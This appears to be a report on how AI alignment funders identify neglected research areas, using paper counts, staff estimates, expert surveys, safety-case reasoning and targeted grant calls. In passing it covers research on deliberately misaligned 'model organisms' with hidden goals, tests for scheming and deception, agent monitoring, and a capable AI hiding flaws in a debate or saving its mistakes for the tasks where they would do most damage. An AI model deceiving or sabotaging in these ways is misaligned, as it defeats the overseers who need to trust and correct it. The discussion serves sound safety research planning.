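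The zero for multi-agent safety is partly an accident of the same kind. DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, but titles like "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search terms. With only 80 papers, each one adds more than a percentage point to its row, so the order of the bottom seven rows means very little. These errors are too small to explain the gap between 31 papers and one or two. Stein-Perlman's own complaint is that counting papers ignores their quality.

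### How the forecasts turned out

Delaney and colleagues called their predictions tentative. Two years later, the forecast of continued neglect looks wrong for model organisms, half right for multi-agent safety and mostly right for safety by design. These judgments are based on individual papers and announcements, not on a new count.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, deliberately trained a misaligned model by rewarding it with a scoring model that it could exploit. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they then judged auditing methods by how well each helped to diagnose the problem. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, cites several similar studies from 2025, including Anthropic's tests on a suite of dishonest models.

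Delaney and colleagues did allow for this, noting that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered model organisms and might continue the work even if it went against the company's incentives. They were right about Anthropic but misjudged the category, and a funder who read only the summary would have expected slow progress.

They also seem to have missed that a company can have an incentive to pay for research that supports other work it has to do. They treated model organisms as nearly useless to a company because findings from simpler models wouldn't improve its products. But a company that wants to check its models for hidden goals needs a model with a known hidden goal to test its methods on.

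The effect on regulation was also ambiguous. Delaney and colleagues thought companies might avoid model organisms for fear of producing evidence that AI can be deceptive. The same LessWrong commenter pointed out that this depends on what a company expects to find. If researchers try to build deceptive models and struggle, that suggests alignment is easier than people feared, which weakens the case for regulation. Concern about regulation could therefore encourage or discourage this research, so it is a poor basis for predicting what companies will do.

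Multi-agent safety is harder to classify. Delaney and colleagues expected it to matter more to companies as they released more AI agents, but thought the difficulty of assigning blame might still deter them from working on it. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) cites the company's own recent work on the subject and announces its share in the joint call for outside research. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026) names a Google DeepMind paper as one of three inspirations for that call. Google DeepMind clearly cares about the problem, but it also says that no single lab can solve it, and it is sharing the cost with other funders. Arrow's argument predicts roughly this when the benefits go to everyone who uses AI agents.

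Whether multi-agent safety is still neglected depends on the threshold for neglect, and Delaney and colleagues didn't set one. If they had predicted, say, fewer than ten company papers a year or less than $5 million in company funding, anyone could now check the forecast. Without a threshold, readers can disagree about whether the same events support it.

For safety by design, the best figures are on agent foundations, which tries to give exact mathematical definitions of ideas such as agency and optimisation. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers the whole field and not only companies, reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The share fell partly because other kinds of safety research grew quickly, but total output would have had to grow about 29-fold for the number of agent foundations papers to hold steady.

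Commercial incentives may not be the reason for the decline. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit and long one of the main champions of agent foundations, moved away from it after growing pessimistic about getting significant results in time. That looks more like a judgement that the problem is intractable. Another part of safety by design has attracted public money. ARIA, a British government research agency, put £59 million into a programme that aims to build AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. Delaney and colleagues said that this area would get plenty of attention whatever companies did. Correctly predicting what companies will do is therefore not enough to predict which problems will be neglected.

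### Values, regulation and access

An obvious objection to the economic argument is that people at AI companies care about more than profit, and the model organisms result supports it. Reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding all three companies in the study. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suspect that this reflects its particular history and values more than incentives all companies share. They still left values out of their analysis because it was unclear which kinds of research those values would favour, and companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

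That was a reasonable choice for a general forecast, but a funder deciding whether to support research on model organisms in 2024 didn't need one. The funder could have asked who at Anthropic worked on model organisms and whether the team was hiring. Work that depends on a few people's convictions can also end when they leave or when the company needs them elsewhere.

Regulation can make companies do research that the market wouldn't reward. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, and research on unlearning grew out of such privacy concerns. Rules that require safety tests give companies a reason to develop tests. But regulators can't sensibly demand a method that nobody has made work, so they can do little for safety by design until someone gets promising results. The prospect of regulation can also discourage research. A company might worry that better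 interpretability tools would lead sooner to burdensome rules that depend on them, or that a court would hold it negligent for ignoring a flaw its own researchers had found. Regulation probably helps most with problems that can soon yield checkable answers, and companies already have the most reason to work on those.

The objection about access is more practical. Outsiders lack frontier models, so companies may be the only ones who can make progress on a problem, even if they have little incentive to try. This is true of some problems, and a grant to a university to work on them would achieve little without an agreement on access. Access matters much less for other problems. For example, Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve interpretability methods without the largest models.

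In February 2026, OpenAI argued in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that companies are best placed for work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". Comparative advantage depends on what a researcher gives up to do a piece of work. A company's researchers might be better than a university's at both theory and experiments on frontier models. But time they spend on theory takes them away from experiments that nobody else can run, so it can still make sense to leave the theory to the university.

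OpenAI's other reason for supporting outside researchers is that today's main methods may stop working as AI improves, and the world would then need ideas that don't depend on them. OpenAI mentions conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" research that may not fit any one organisation's plans. This view is convenient for a company that wants to keep its own researchers on work tied to its models. It is also useful to funders, because it describes the kind of alignment research the company would rather others did.

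### Whether company donations fill the gap

Companies that know they leave useful research undone could pay others to do it. When OpenAI made its statement, it also gave $7.5 million to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund's total. The fund's grants usually run from £50,000 to £1 million. They cover subjects such as complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography, most of which are only distantly related to OpenAI's products.

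The gift's terms are good because it creates no new programme or selection process, and OpenAI says that it has no influence over the existing one. The money lets the fund support more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. Without the gift, most of that additional research probably wouldn't have happened in this round, unless another funder was about to step in.

But $7.5 million is less than 5% of Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants in 2025. Donations are also subject to the free-rider problem they are supposed to solve. If OpenAI pays for a theorem and the mathematician publishes it, Google DeepMind and Anthropic can use it for free. Each company has some incentive to wait for the others to pay, so there is little reason to expect donations to reach the right level on their own. And money alone doesn't give researchers access to unreleased models.

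Company funding can also influence which topics researchers study. In the cancer trials, private sponsors favoured questions with quick answers more strongly than public sponsors did, which skewed the overall evidence without anyone having to falsify results. An AI company that chose which outside projects to fund might well pick ones that resembled its own work. OpenAI avoided this by letting the AI Security Institute choose the projects.

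A sponsor with a stake in the result can bias the findings. Delaney and colleagues worry about this with safety evaluations. If AI companies pay outside firms to design tests, the firms may learn that easy tests bring repeat business, as seems to have happened with some financial auditors. They conclude that governments and philanthropists should support independent work on evaluations however much the companies spend on it. A subject with many published papers can still lack researchers who are independent enough to report unfavorable results.

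The risk is much smaller for a theorem, which other mathematicians can check. But OpenAI now pays for part of the AI Security Institute's grant programme, and the institute also tests OpenAI's models before release. Nothing suggests that this has made its tests less strict. It would still be safer for the institute to keep its testing staff separate from anyone who asks companies for money.

Private owners of research results can also block work that they aren't doing themselves. Nelson describes a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University whose patent on a way of recognising stem cells went exclusively to one company. A second company was first to find a workable method of isolating the cells, but it lost a patent suit and in effect closed down. Nelson also describes how Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to restrict other people's research on those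 genes. A public fund that accepts company money can guard against such restrictions by requiring its grantees to publish their results and let anyone build on them.

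## How funders look for neglected problems

Commercial incentives suggest where to look for neglected problems, but the 2024 forecast about model organisms shows that predictions based on them can be very wrong, so a funder also needs to find out who is working on what. It can count papers or people, ask experts, work backwards from what an argument for safety would need, or invite applications and see who applies. None of these methods measures neglect directly, and they fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use more than one.

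### Counting papers

The 2024 study of company research covered 80 papers. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five AI companies and six American universities. About half had a word such as "safety", "bias" or "oversight" in the title or abstract. A language model then checked the titles and abstracts of these papers, kept 1,178 as safety and reliability research, and put each into one of eight categories.

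Strauss and colleagues also searched the whole collection for words linked to the risks of AI products in everyday use, such as misinformation and medical errors. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By this count, companies published 67 papers on these risks and universities 217. None covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them. Universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, but about six for every company paper on medicine or misinformation.

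The 67 papers are 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Many of the gaps are also outside alignment, but some are alignment problems, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is a clear failure to act as intended.

Errors in this method usually come from how papers are labelled. The language model could give each paper only one category, and it put several well-cited papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment or elsewhere, so the totals for "post-deployment risks and model traits" leave them out. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and listed the papers separately. Their search terms for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper about diagnosing patients might not count. Citation counts are even less reliable. The database has no citation figure for OpenAI's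 best-known paper on human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

A paper count also can't show that a gap matters. Strauss and colleagues used lawsuits to show this, including nearly 30 over copyright and others over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Lawsuits are decent evidence that a harm is real, but they come after the harm, so they are little help with AI systems that nobody has built yet.

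### Counting people

Staff numbers are closer to what a funder wants to know, because salaries are a large part of the cost of research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides a year of work into about 70 research agendas and estimates the full-time staff on most of them. Arb gathered more than 3,000 links, filtered them with a language model and then by hand, and kept about 800. It spent roughly two hours on each entry, then asked ten friends to review the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew.

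| Research agenda | Estimated staff | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, another kind of interpretability | 50–100 | 44 |
| AI with guarantees of safety | 10–100 | 5 |
| Control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 10–15 | 12 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 10 | 12 |
| Proofs that a safety method works, given enough resources | 5–10 | 4 |
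| Formal theory of AI that accepts correction | 1–10 | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents | 3 | 6 |

Paper counts can be a poor guide to how many people work on a problem. Sparse coding has more listed outputs than reverse engineering but about half the staff. The formal theory of AI that accepts correction has ten outputs from at most ten people, so a funder who counted papers would greatly overestimate its staff.

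Some of the estimates are very wide. By the formula in the second section, control is ten times as neglected if five people work on it as if 50 do. The estimates are most useful for telling very large areas from very small ones. Arb thinks more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by optimising their output, and three work on the learning-theoretic agenda, a gap too large to be explained by any plausible error. The rows can't be reliably added up, because the same people can appear under several agendas.

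Arb's use of language models also caused at least one mistake. A commenter from AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research, pointed out that its entry listed three papers under invented titles and a critique that didn't seem to exist. Arb has since corrected the entry. The commenter wondered how many other entries had the same problem. Funders should check any entry that matters to a decision.

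The more basic limitation is that a list of agendas can help funders find small agendas, but not problems that nobody has named and written a paper about. Arb admits that its list mostly captures "legible work on legible problems".

### Asking experts

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security and asked specialists to rate them. They invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of important papers in each area, and 53 replied. Respondents chose the categories they knew and scored each area from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed with two statements:

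- Importance: solving the area's main challenges would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, which left 76.

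| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models scheme, deceive or persuade people, or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
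| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 74 | Double descent (why oversized networks can still generalise) | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | Loss landscapes (the mathematics of how training finds solutions) | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

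The order of the top few areas means very little. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead, it would have fallen to sixth. Respondents' broad preference for testing and monitoring over theory is more believable. Two of the areas where they agreed most, monitoring of AI agents and detection of hidden abilities, had nine and 16 raters respectively.

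Part of the preference for testing comes from the question's two-year horizon, which counts against the slow research that companies are likely to neglect. For instance, trying to extract what a model knows but doesn't report scored 4.25 for importance but 3.25 for tractability, and finished 39th. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this problem and list such areas separately.

"Tractability" also means something different in the survey than in the neglectedness formula. In the formula, it means what a percentage increase in resources would achieve, while the survey asked about a fixed $10 million, which goes further in a small field. Respondents who thought about existing spending therefore included neglectedness in their scores, and a funder who multiplied those scores by neglectedness would count it twice. But respondents may not have thought about existing spending. Tests of dangerous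 abilities scored very well even though Arb estimates that more than 100 people work on evaluating what AI models can do. Multi-agent safety looks good whether or not respondents considered existing spending, with three areas in the top 11 and only 20 to 25 people on the two agendas in Arb's table.

Averages can also hide useful disagreement. The closest match to safety by design in the survey was "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", which ranked a mediocre 45th, but its ratings, from 12 respondents, varied more than any other item's. Some experts apparently thought it was excellent and others thought it was close to useless. A funder would learn more by asking both groups for their reasons than by using the average.

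The method works least well for the most neglected problems, which funders most need help finding, because few experts can rate them. The 29 dropped areas include tests of whether AI can automate AI research, and methods for preventing AI from concentrating power. They also include every area of fairness and privacy, which are large fields, so a lack of ratings isn't evidence of neglect. Respondents also mostly rated their own specialities. O'Brien and colleagues find it encouraging that 52 of 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable, but most researchers would probably recommend their own field.

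### Working backwards from a safety argument

A funder can look for neglected problems by writing out a structured argument that an AI system is safe, which engineers call a safety case, and turning any claims that nobody can support into research questions. This method starts from the goal, whereas counts and surveys start from existing research.

Suppose a developer trains an AI system through debate and wants to show that it gives honest answers to questions people can't check. A simplified argument has four claims:

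1. Honesty is the winning strategy in the debate.
2. Training leads the system to that strategy.
3. The system stays honest once people use it for real work.
4. Its remaining mistakes don't add up to a disaster.

The first and fourth claims have known weaknesses. For the first, a dishonest debater might construct an argument so long and tangled that its opponent knows it has a flaw but can't find it. For the fourth, learning theory can sometimes show that a system will be wrong only rarely, say once in 1,000 tasks. In a million tasks that means 1,000 mistakes, and if they fall at random, most will do little harm. But a capable system with bad intentions could save its mistakes for the tasks where they would do the most damage, and the usual theory doesn't cover that case.

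Specialists from other fields can work on these gaps once someone has put them in familiar terms. Complexity theorists have spent decades studying how a weak checker can verify the work of a powerful and untrustworthy prover. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, therefore asks when methods that rely on humans or weaker AI to supervise stronger AI have "desirable equilibria". An equilibrium is a situation where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In debate between AIs, which is one such method, an equilibrium is desirable if the debaters tell the truth. A theorist who has never trained an AI model could try to prove, for example, that an honest debater can always win without vastly more computing power than a dishonest one.

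That proof would raise a question for economists, because complexity theory usually treats limited reasoning as a limit on computation, but an AI system might also have systematic biases, as people do. UK AISI asks whether other models of limited rationality, perhaps from behavioural economics, would predict meaningfully different behaviour from powerful AI. If they do, a result proved for ideal debaters might not hold for actual AI systems.

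UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* presents its whole agenda as questions for particular disciplines, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The agenda serves a fund called The Alignment Project, whose overview says the fund deliberately concentrates on areas "the AI safety community currently underrates". This is the institute's judgement, but Arb's figures are consistent with it. Arb found only five to ten people working on proofs that a safety method would succeed with enough resources, and named the institute as their only funder.

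The questions also make recruiting easier. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) advertised the fund and a conference to users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Irving wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including people who had never done so.

Working backwards is risky because the problems a funder identifies all depend on the argument it starts with. The institute says that some parts of its agenda are more detailed because its own teams have worked on them, and many of its alignment questions are about scalable oversight and debate. If debate turned out not to work, many of those questions would lose their value at once. A funder can reduce this risk by writing two or three safety arguments, such as one based on debate and another on control, and favouring claims that appear in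 more than one. The claim about badly timed mistakes would probably appear in all of them.

### Asking for applications

A targeted call gives researchers a chance to correct the funder. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical research. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) put a star on eight areas that the organization was especially eager to fund and a dagger on three where applicants would face a high bar.

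Most of the starred areas involved experiments on language models, such as planting hidden flaws in a model to see whether safety training would remove them. The three discouraged areas were more transparent AI designs, conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, and completely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy discouraged the last of these even though it saw a real possibility that no existing approach would be good enough. Proposals for completely new approaches are hard to judge, and Open Philanthropy said its list was biased toward areas its grant evaluators knew.

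That admission matters because other people made different lists at around the same time. The British fund sought theorists. Open Philanthropy invited theoretical work on why models generalise as they do, which is close to the area that came second to last in the expert survey. When competent people disagree this much, a funder shouldn't treat any one list as a reliable guide to what is neglected. Areas that one funder avoids because its staff don't know them are good places for a funder with different staff to look.

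Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words in the first step of its call for proposals and encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. It described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. Applications can reveal people and projects that no database contains. If an important area attracts no good proposals, the funder also learns that money alone won't be enough.

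The stars make these results harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy advised applicants with several interests to choose a starred topic, so a flood of proposals on starred topics might only show that applicants followed this advice. Some applicants will also relabel work they were already doing, describing it in the funder's preferred terms. An open category helps, as does asking applicants what they would do without the grant. Open Philanthropy said it would fund some research outside its 21 areas, though at a lower priority.

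AE Studio's alignment staff, about 15 people by Arb's estimate, look for promising but overlooked ideas from any research agenda, work with theorists who need engineers, and build quick prototypes. One project trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope that it will deceive people less. Unlike the other methods, a prototype can show whether an idea works at all.

AE Studio favours methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make AI both safer and more capable. Because these are the methods companies have the strongest reasons to develop themselves, favouring them is a poor way to find problems that companies will keep neglecting, though it is a sensible way to find ideas they will adopt.

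### Putting the methods together

A funder can use each method to cover for another's weakness. One reasonable procedure, with rough guesses at the time it would take one experienced grantmaker, is:

1. Write two or three arguments for the safety of a future AI system and choose about ten claims with weak support (two weeks).
2. Count the people and papers on each one, including work that other disciplines do under other names (four weeks).
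3. Ask AI companies what they are doing without publishing it, and what they plan to do next (one week).
4. Interview about five experts on each problem, including some who considered working on it and decided not to (three weeks).
5. Publish a call with an open category, read the proposals and talk to the best applicants (four weeks).
6. Write down how much work each problem will get without the funder, with a number and a date, and check later.

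The third step requires talking to people. Anthropic has published a list of open problems that its alignment researchers consider important, but says it isn't a list of what the company is working on, so a funder can't tell from it which problems Anthropic will leave alone.

These steps add up to about 14 weeks of a grantmaker's time. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 come to about $13 million for each person it has working on AI safety. At that rate, one person would handle nearly $4 million in grants in 14 weeks, and somebody would have to postpone those grants or consider them less carefully. If the search moved $10 million to a problem where it did twice as much good, the gain would be equivalent to another $10 million in ordinary grants, and the time would be well spent. A funder with only $1 million to give would gain too little from the same search to justify the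 time.

The call for proposals is probably the hardest step to keep within its budget. At Open Philanthropy's usual grant sizes of $50,000 to $5 million, $40 million could pay for between eight and 800 grants. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer every expression of interest within two weeks and to decide on full proposals within about two months. It expected small grants to need only a short video call and larger ones to need further discussion. A grantmaker under such time pressure will be tempted to choose familiar topics, because they take less time to evaluate. A shortage of staff can therefore cause the bias toward familiar areas that Open Philanthropy admitted to.

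One good published search would cover most of the first four steps for every funder. That creates the same free-rider problem that companies have with basic research, and funders seem to pay for very little of this work. Coefficient Giving paid for Arb's review, but Arb could spend only about two hours on each agenda. O'Brien and colleagues got fewer responses than they wanted and are considering paying respondents next time. The conceptual research that Open Philanthropy discouraged in 2025 included work on which research approaches are most promising. Two or three people working full-time to identify what alignment research is missing would cost very little compared with the grants they could improve.

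## What it costs to move researchers to a new problem

Most of the people who could work on a neglected problem are busy with something else. A switching cost is what a researcher loses in time, output and standing by moving to a new problem. A complexity theorist who takes up AI debate, for example, has to learn how language models behave, may publish nothing for a year, and then has to submit to conferences where nobody knows them. A grant has to make up for these losses to change anyone's plans, so $1 million offered for a topic usually buys less than $1 million of new work on it. Some of the money also goes to people who would have done the same research anyway.

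### The price of a small move

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate switching costs. Scientists propose most NIH projects themselves, but the agency also issues targeted calls, each with its own money and review panel. Some calls respond to requests from Congress. NIH staff told Myers that they also use calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, and the head of its mental health institute said one purpose was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected".

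Myers used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to measure how far each scientist would have to move. The algorithm gives two documents a higher similarity score when they share topics, especially rare ones. Myers compared the objectives of each call with each scientist's earlier papers, for about 20 million scientist-call pairs, and then looked at who applied.

On average, a scientist had about a 5.5 in 10,000 chance of applying to a given call. In one version of the model, a call that was one standard deviation closer to the scientist's past work raised that chance by 17.5 in 10,000. A budget one standard deviation larger raised it by only 4.1 in 10,000, even after Myers adjusted for the extra rivals that a large budget attracts. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about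 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Moving a scientist by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of a 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in the same species and next testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV.

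The NIH's awards under targeted calls were 8% to 22% larger than comparable open grants, far short of four times as large. Most of the scientists who applied were already working on similar problems. They also seem to have been more productive than other applicants, which Myers thinks may more than offset the extra cost. Targeted calls can therefore be good value even though getting a particular scientist to change direction is expensive.

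### A worked example for alignment

Suppose a foundation has $4 million a year for the theory of AI debate, and complexity theorists who already work on closely related questions will take up the problem for grants of $250,000 a year. The foundation can then support 16 groups. If it has to recruit theorists whose work is one standard deviation further from the problem, and the factor of four holds, each grant must be $1 million a year and the foundation can support four groups.

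That is the pessimistic reading, because a professor with a $1 million grant can hire students and postdocs, and four large groups might do as much as 16 small ones. The loss is greatest when extra money doesn't help much, as can happen in pure theory, where the main input is often a few people's time.

If the whole factor of four is lost, a $1 million grant to the small problem in the earlier example buys only $250,000 worth of work. Its advantage over the crowded problem falls from a factor of 41 to about 12, which is still large. But if companies are about to move in, the advantage falls from about 2 to about a half, so the crowded problem is the better choice unless specialists in the small one are available.

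Funders can attract people for less than it would cost to quadruple every grant. Myers's estimate is about expected funding, which depends on the chance of winning as well as the size of the award. A 10% chance of $250,000 a year is worth $25,000 a year on average, and a 20% chance of $500,000 is worth $100,000. A funder could get from the first to the second by doubling the size of its four grants and inviting 20 well-chosen people to compete for them instead of 40, which would only double its spending.

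A funder can also shorten the move by describing the problem in the terms of a researcher's own discipline, as the AI Security Institute does. A theorist who can use familiar tools has less to learn and can still publish in their usual venues.

The factor of four probably doesn't transfer to alignment. Much of Myers's data comes from the early 2000s, and in biomedicine a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A machine learning researcher can usually move to a new problem with the same code and rented computers. The rapid growth of research on learning from human feedback suggests AI researchers can move quickly when companies want the results. A neglected problem lacks that demand and may offer few jobs afterwards. Without an estimate for alignment, a funder should expect some multiple and test it, for instance by asking people who declined to apply what would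 have changed their minds.

### What moving does to the work

Researchers who move to a new problem tend to produce less influential work at first. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, studied about 26 million papers and well over a million US patents. They measured the size of a paper's pivot by comparing the mix of journals it cites with the mix cited in the author's earlier work, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). For patents, they used technology classes instead of journals.

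A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7% of papers with the smallest pivots were hits, against about 2% of those with the largest. The penalty has grown over the past five decades, and it appears across fields, career stages and funding arrangements.

This pattern could arise even if moving did no harm, if people tend to change topic when their old work is going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that researchers didn't choose. When other people's papers were retracted, scientists who had been building on them moved further from their earlier work, and their later work had less impact. The COVID-19 pandemic also pulled people toward a new topic. Papers on it were very heavily cited on average, but those whose authors had moved furthest still did worse than the others. The pandemic evidence is more relevant to a funder because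 it shows a penalty even on a problem with plenty of money and attention.

An outside review of an earlier version, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but called the benefits of pivoting underexplored. It also raised other possible explanations for the penalty, such as changes in what journals prefer, and questioned using journals as a stand-in for fields. The last objection matters for alignment because the measure could count a mathematician who applies an old proof technique to AI debate as making a huge pivot, but barely register an engineer's move from chatbots to interpretability, since papers on both subjects cite the same conferences.

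Citations are also a poor measure of what an alignment funder wants. A paper on a neglected problem has few potential readers, so it may get few citations even if it is excellent. A low citation count still hurts the researcher's job applications, which is a reason to offer a longer grant.

### Whether targeted calls change what people do

Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, followed the applicants to 21 targeted calls from a Swedish foundation. Between 2011 and 2018 the calls drew 1,234 applications, and 152 won. Mancuso and Broström used software to compare each call's text with the applicants' papers from five years before the call to five years after, and matched the applicants with similar Swedish scientists who hadn't applied.

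Applicants moved toward the call by 0.12 standard deviations more than the matched scientists, and losers moved about as much as winners. Mancuso and Broström think that writing a proposal gives people new ideas and collaborators, which they pursue with other money if they lose. If so, a call has much of its effect before the funder awards anything, and it makes sense to put effort into describing the problem well and helping people write proposals.

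But people who apply to a call on a topic may already have been planning to move to it, and matching them on past papers can't remove that difference. With only 152 winners, the study could also have missed a modest effect of the funding. Myers did find that winners of NIH calls at first published work closer to the call, though the similarity faded within a few years.

Other studies also find that researchers drift back to their old topics. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (2024), scientists with grants for a set theme changed their interests more than those with open grants, but both groups tended to revert when the money ended. The Research on Research Institute studied Norwegian and Swiss grants in *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* and concluded, according to Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for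 specific fields can enduringly reshape*, that targeted calls don't change what scientists study in the longer term. A temporary move may be enough to produce one theorem, but it is a serious weakness if the funder wants a research community.

### Detecting relabelling

Some applicants relabel their current work to fit a call for proposals, and cautious review panels encourage this. The Good Science Project, which writes about research funding, quotes the longtime Harvard researcher Stuart Schreiber, who concluded that he could win funding only by proposing studies that somebody had already done.

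The similarity software in these studies can help a funder find relabelling. A good match between the proposal and the call means little, since any applicant can copy the call's vocabulary. The applicant's earlier papers are more useful:

| Do earlier papers resemble the call? | Does the proposal resemble earlier papers? | Likely case | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A specialist continuing | Whether the grant adds work or only replaces other money |
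| Yes | No | A specialist trying something new | Whether the new part serves the call |
| No | Yes | Relabelling | Whether any planned experiment or proof is new |
| No | No | A real move, or an empty promise | What the applicant has done to learn the subject |

When comparing texts, the funder should use the proposal's planned methods and leave out the introduction, where most of the relabelling happens. Someone who knows the field should then read the suspicious cases, because a good proposal may apply an old method to a new problem. Text comparison also misses finished work that the applicant hasn't published, so the funder should ask for drafts and code.

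AI makes it easier to write a proposal that fits a call. Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* describes a suggestion that funders use AI to shortlist candidates whose records match what they say in their applications. This might catch false claims, but it would work badly for a funder trying to move researchers to a new problem, because someone who is changing fields won't have a matching record yet.

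Funders can also check what grantees publish afterwards, but drift from the grant's topic proves very little by itself. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024) sorted more than 1.2 million papers from over 90,000 NIH grants into research and disease categories, and 70% of the papers had at least one category that their grant didn't. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers, whose reasons for changing direction included lucky findings, failed experiments and, for some malaria researchers, redeployment to COVID-19. A fair test would compare a grantee's drift with the drift under ordinary open grants.

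### Newcomers and established researchers

A doctoral student has no reputation in another field to lose and has to spend several years learning a field anyway. If a student costs $100,000 a year, five years cost $500,000, which is half of what one established group might need for one year in the example above. But a student needs a supervisor, and a neglected problem has few. The student may also do little independent work for the first two or three years, while an established researcher can start sooner and bring a whole group along.

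Newcomers to a problem can also be experienced researchers from a neighbouring field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to the fields of eminent life scientists who died early. The scientists' collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited. These outsiders chose to enter and often came from nearby fields, so the finding is compatible with the pivot penalty. It suggests that dominant figures can keep good researchers out, though an alignment problem that few people work on is unlikely to have such figures.

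For such a problem, a reasonable first step is to fund a few established researchers from related fields, on condition that they take students. Most of the money can go to students once there is someone to teach them.

### Other people's money

Whether a grant adds work also depends on how it affects other funding. Unsuccessful Swedish applicants kept publishing about as much as the winners, which suggests that many of them found money elsewhere. By contrast, *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines* (Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani, 2023) used evaluators' grades to compare applicants near the funding threshold and found that grants substantially increased publications. The difference may depend on how easily unsuccessful applicants in each system could find another funder.

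Public grants can also attract money from other funders. *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) estimated that a 1% increase in federal funding for a field at an American university was associated with increases of about 0.4% in nonprofit funding and 0.5% in industry funding. These increases are small in dollars because universities get far more from the federal government than from nonprofits or industry. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) found a stronger effect for small energy companies. Winning an early-stage government grant roughly doubled their chance of later raising venture capital. A grant for a working prototype of an alignment method might attract money from companies in a similar way, but a theorem about AI debate probably won't attract much investment.

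When researchers are scarce, extra funding can go mostly to raising their pay. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that American government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, and that ignoring the wage increase could make such spending look 30% to 50% more effective than it was. A similar effect is likely in alignment research when budgets triple in a year and the number of experienced researchers grows more slowly.

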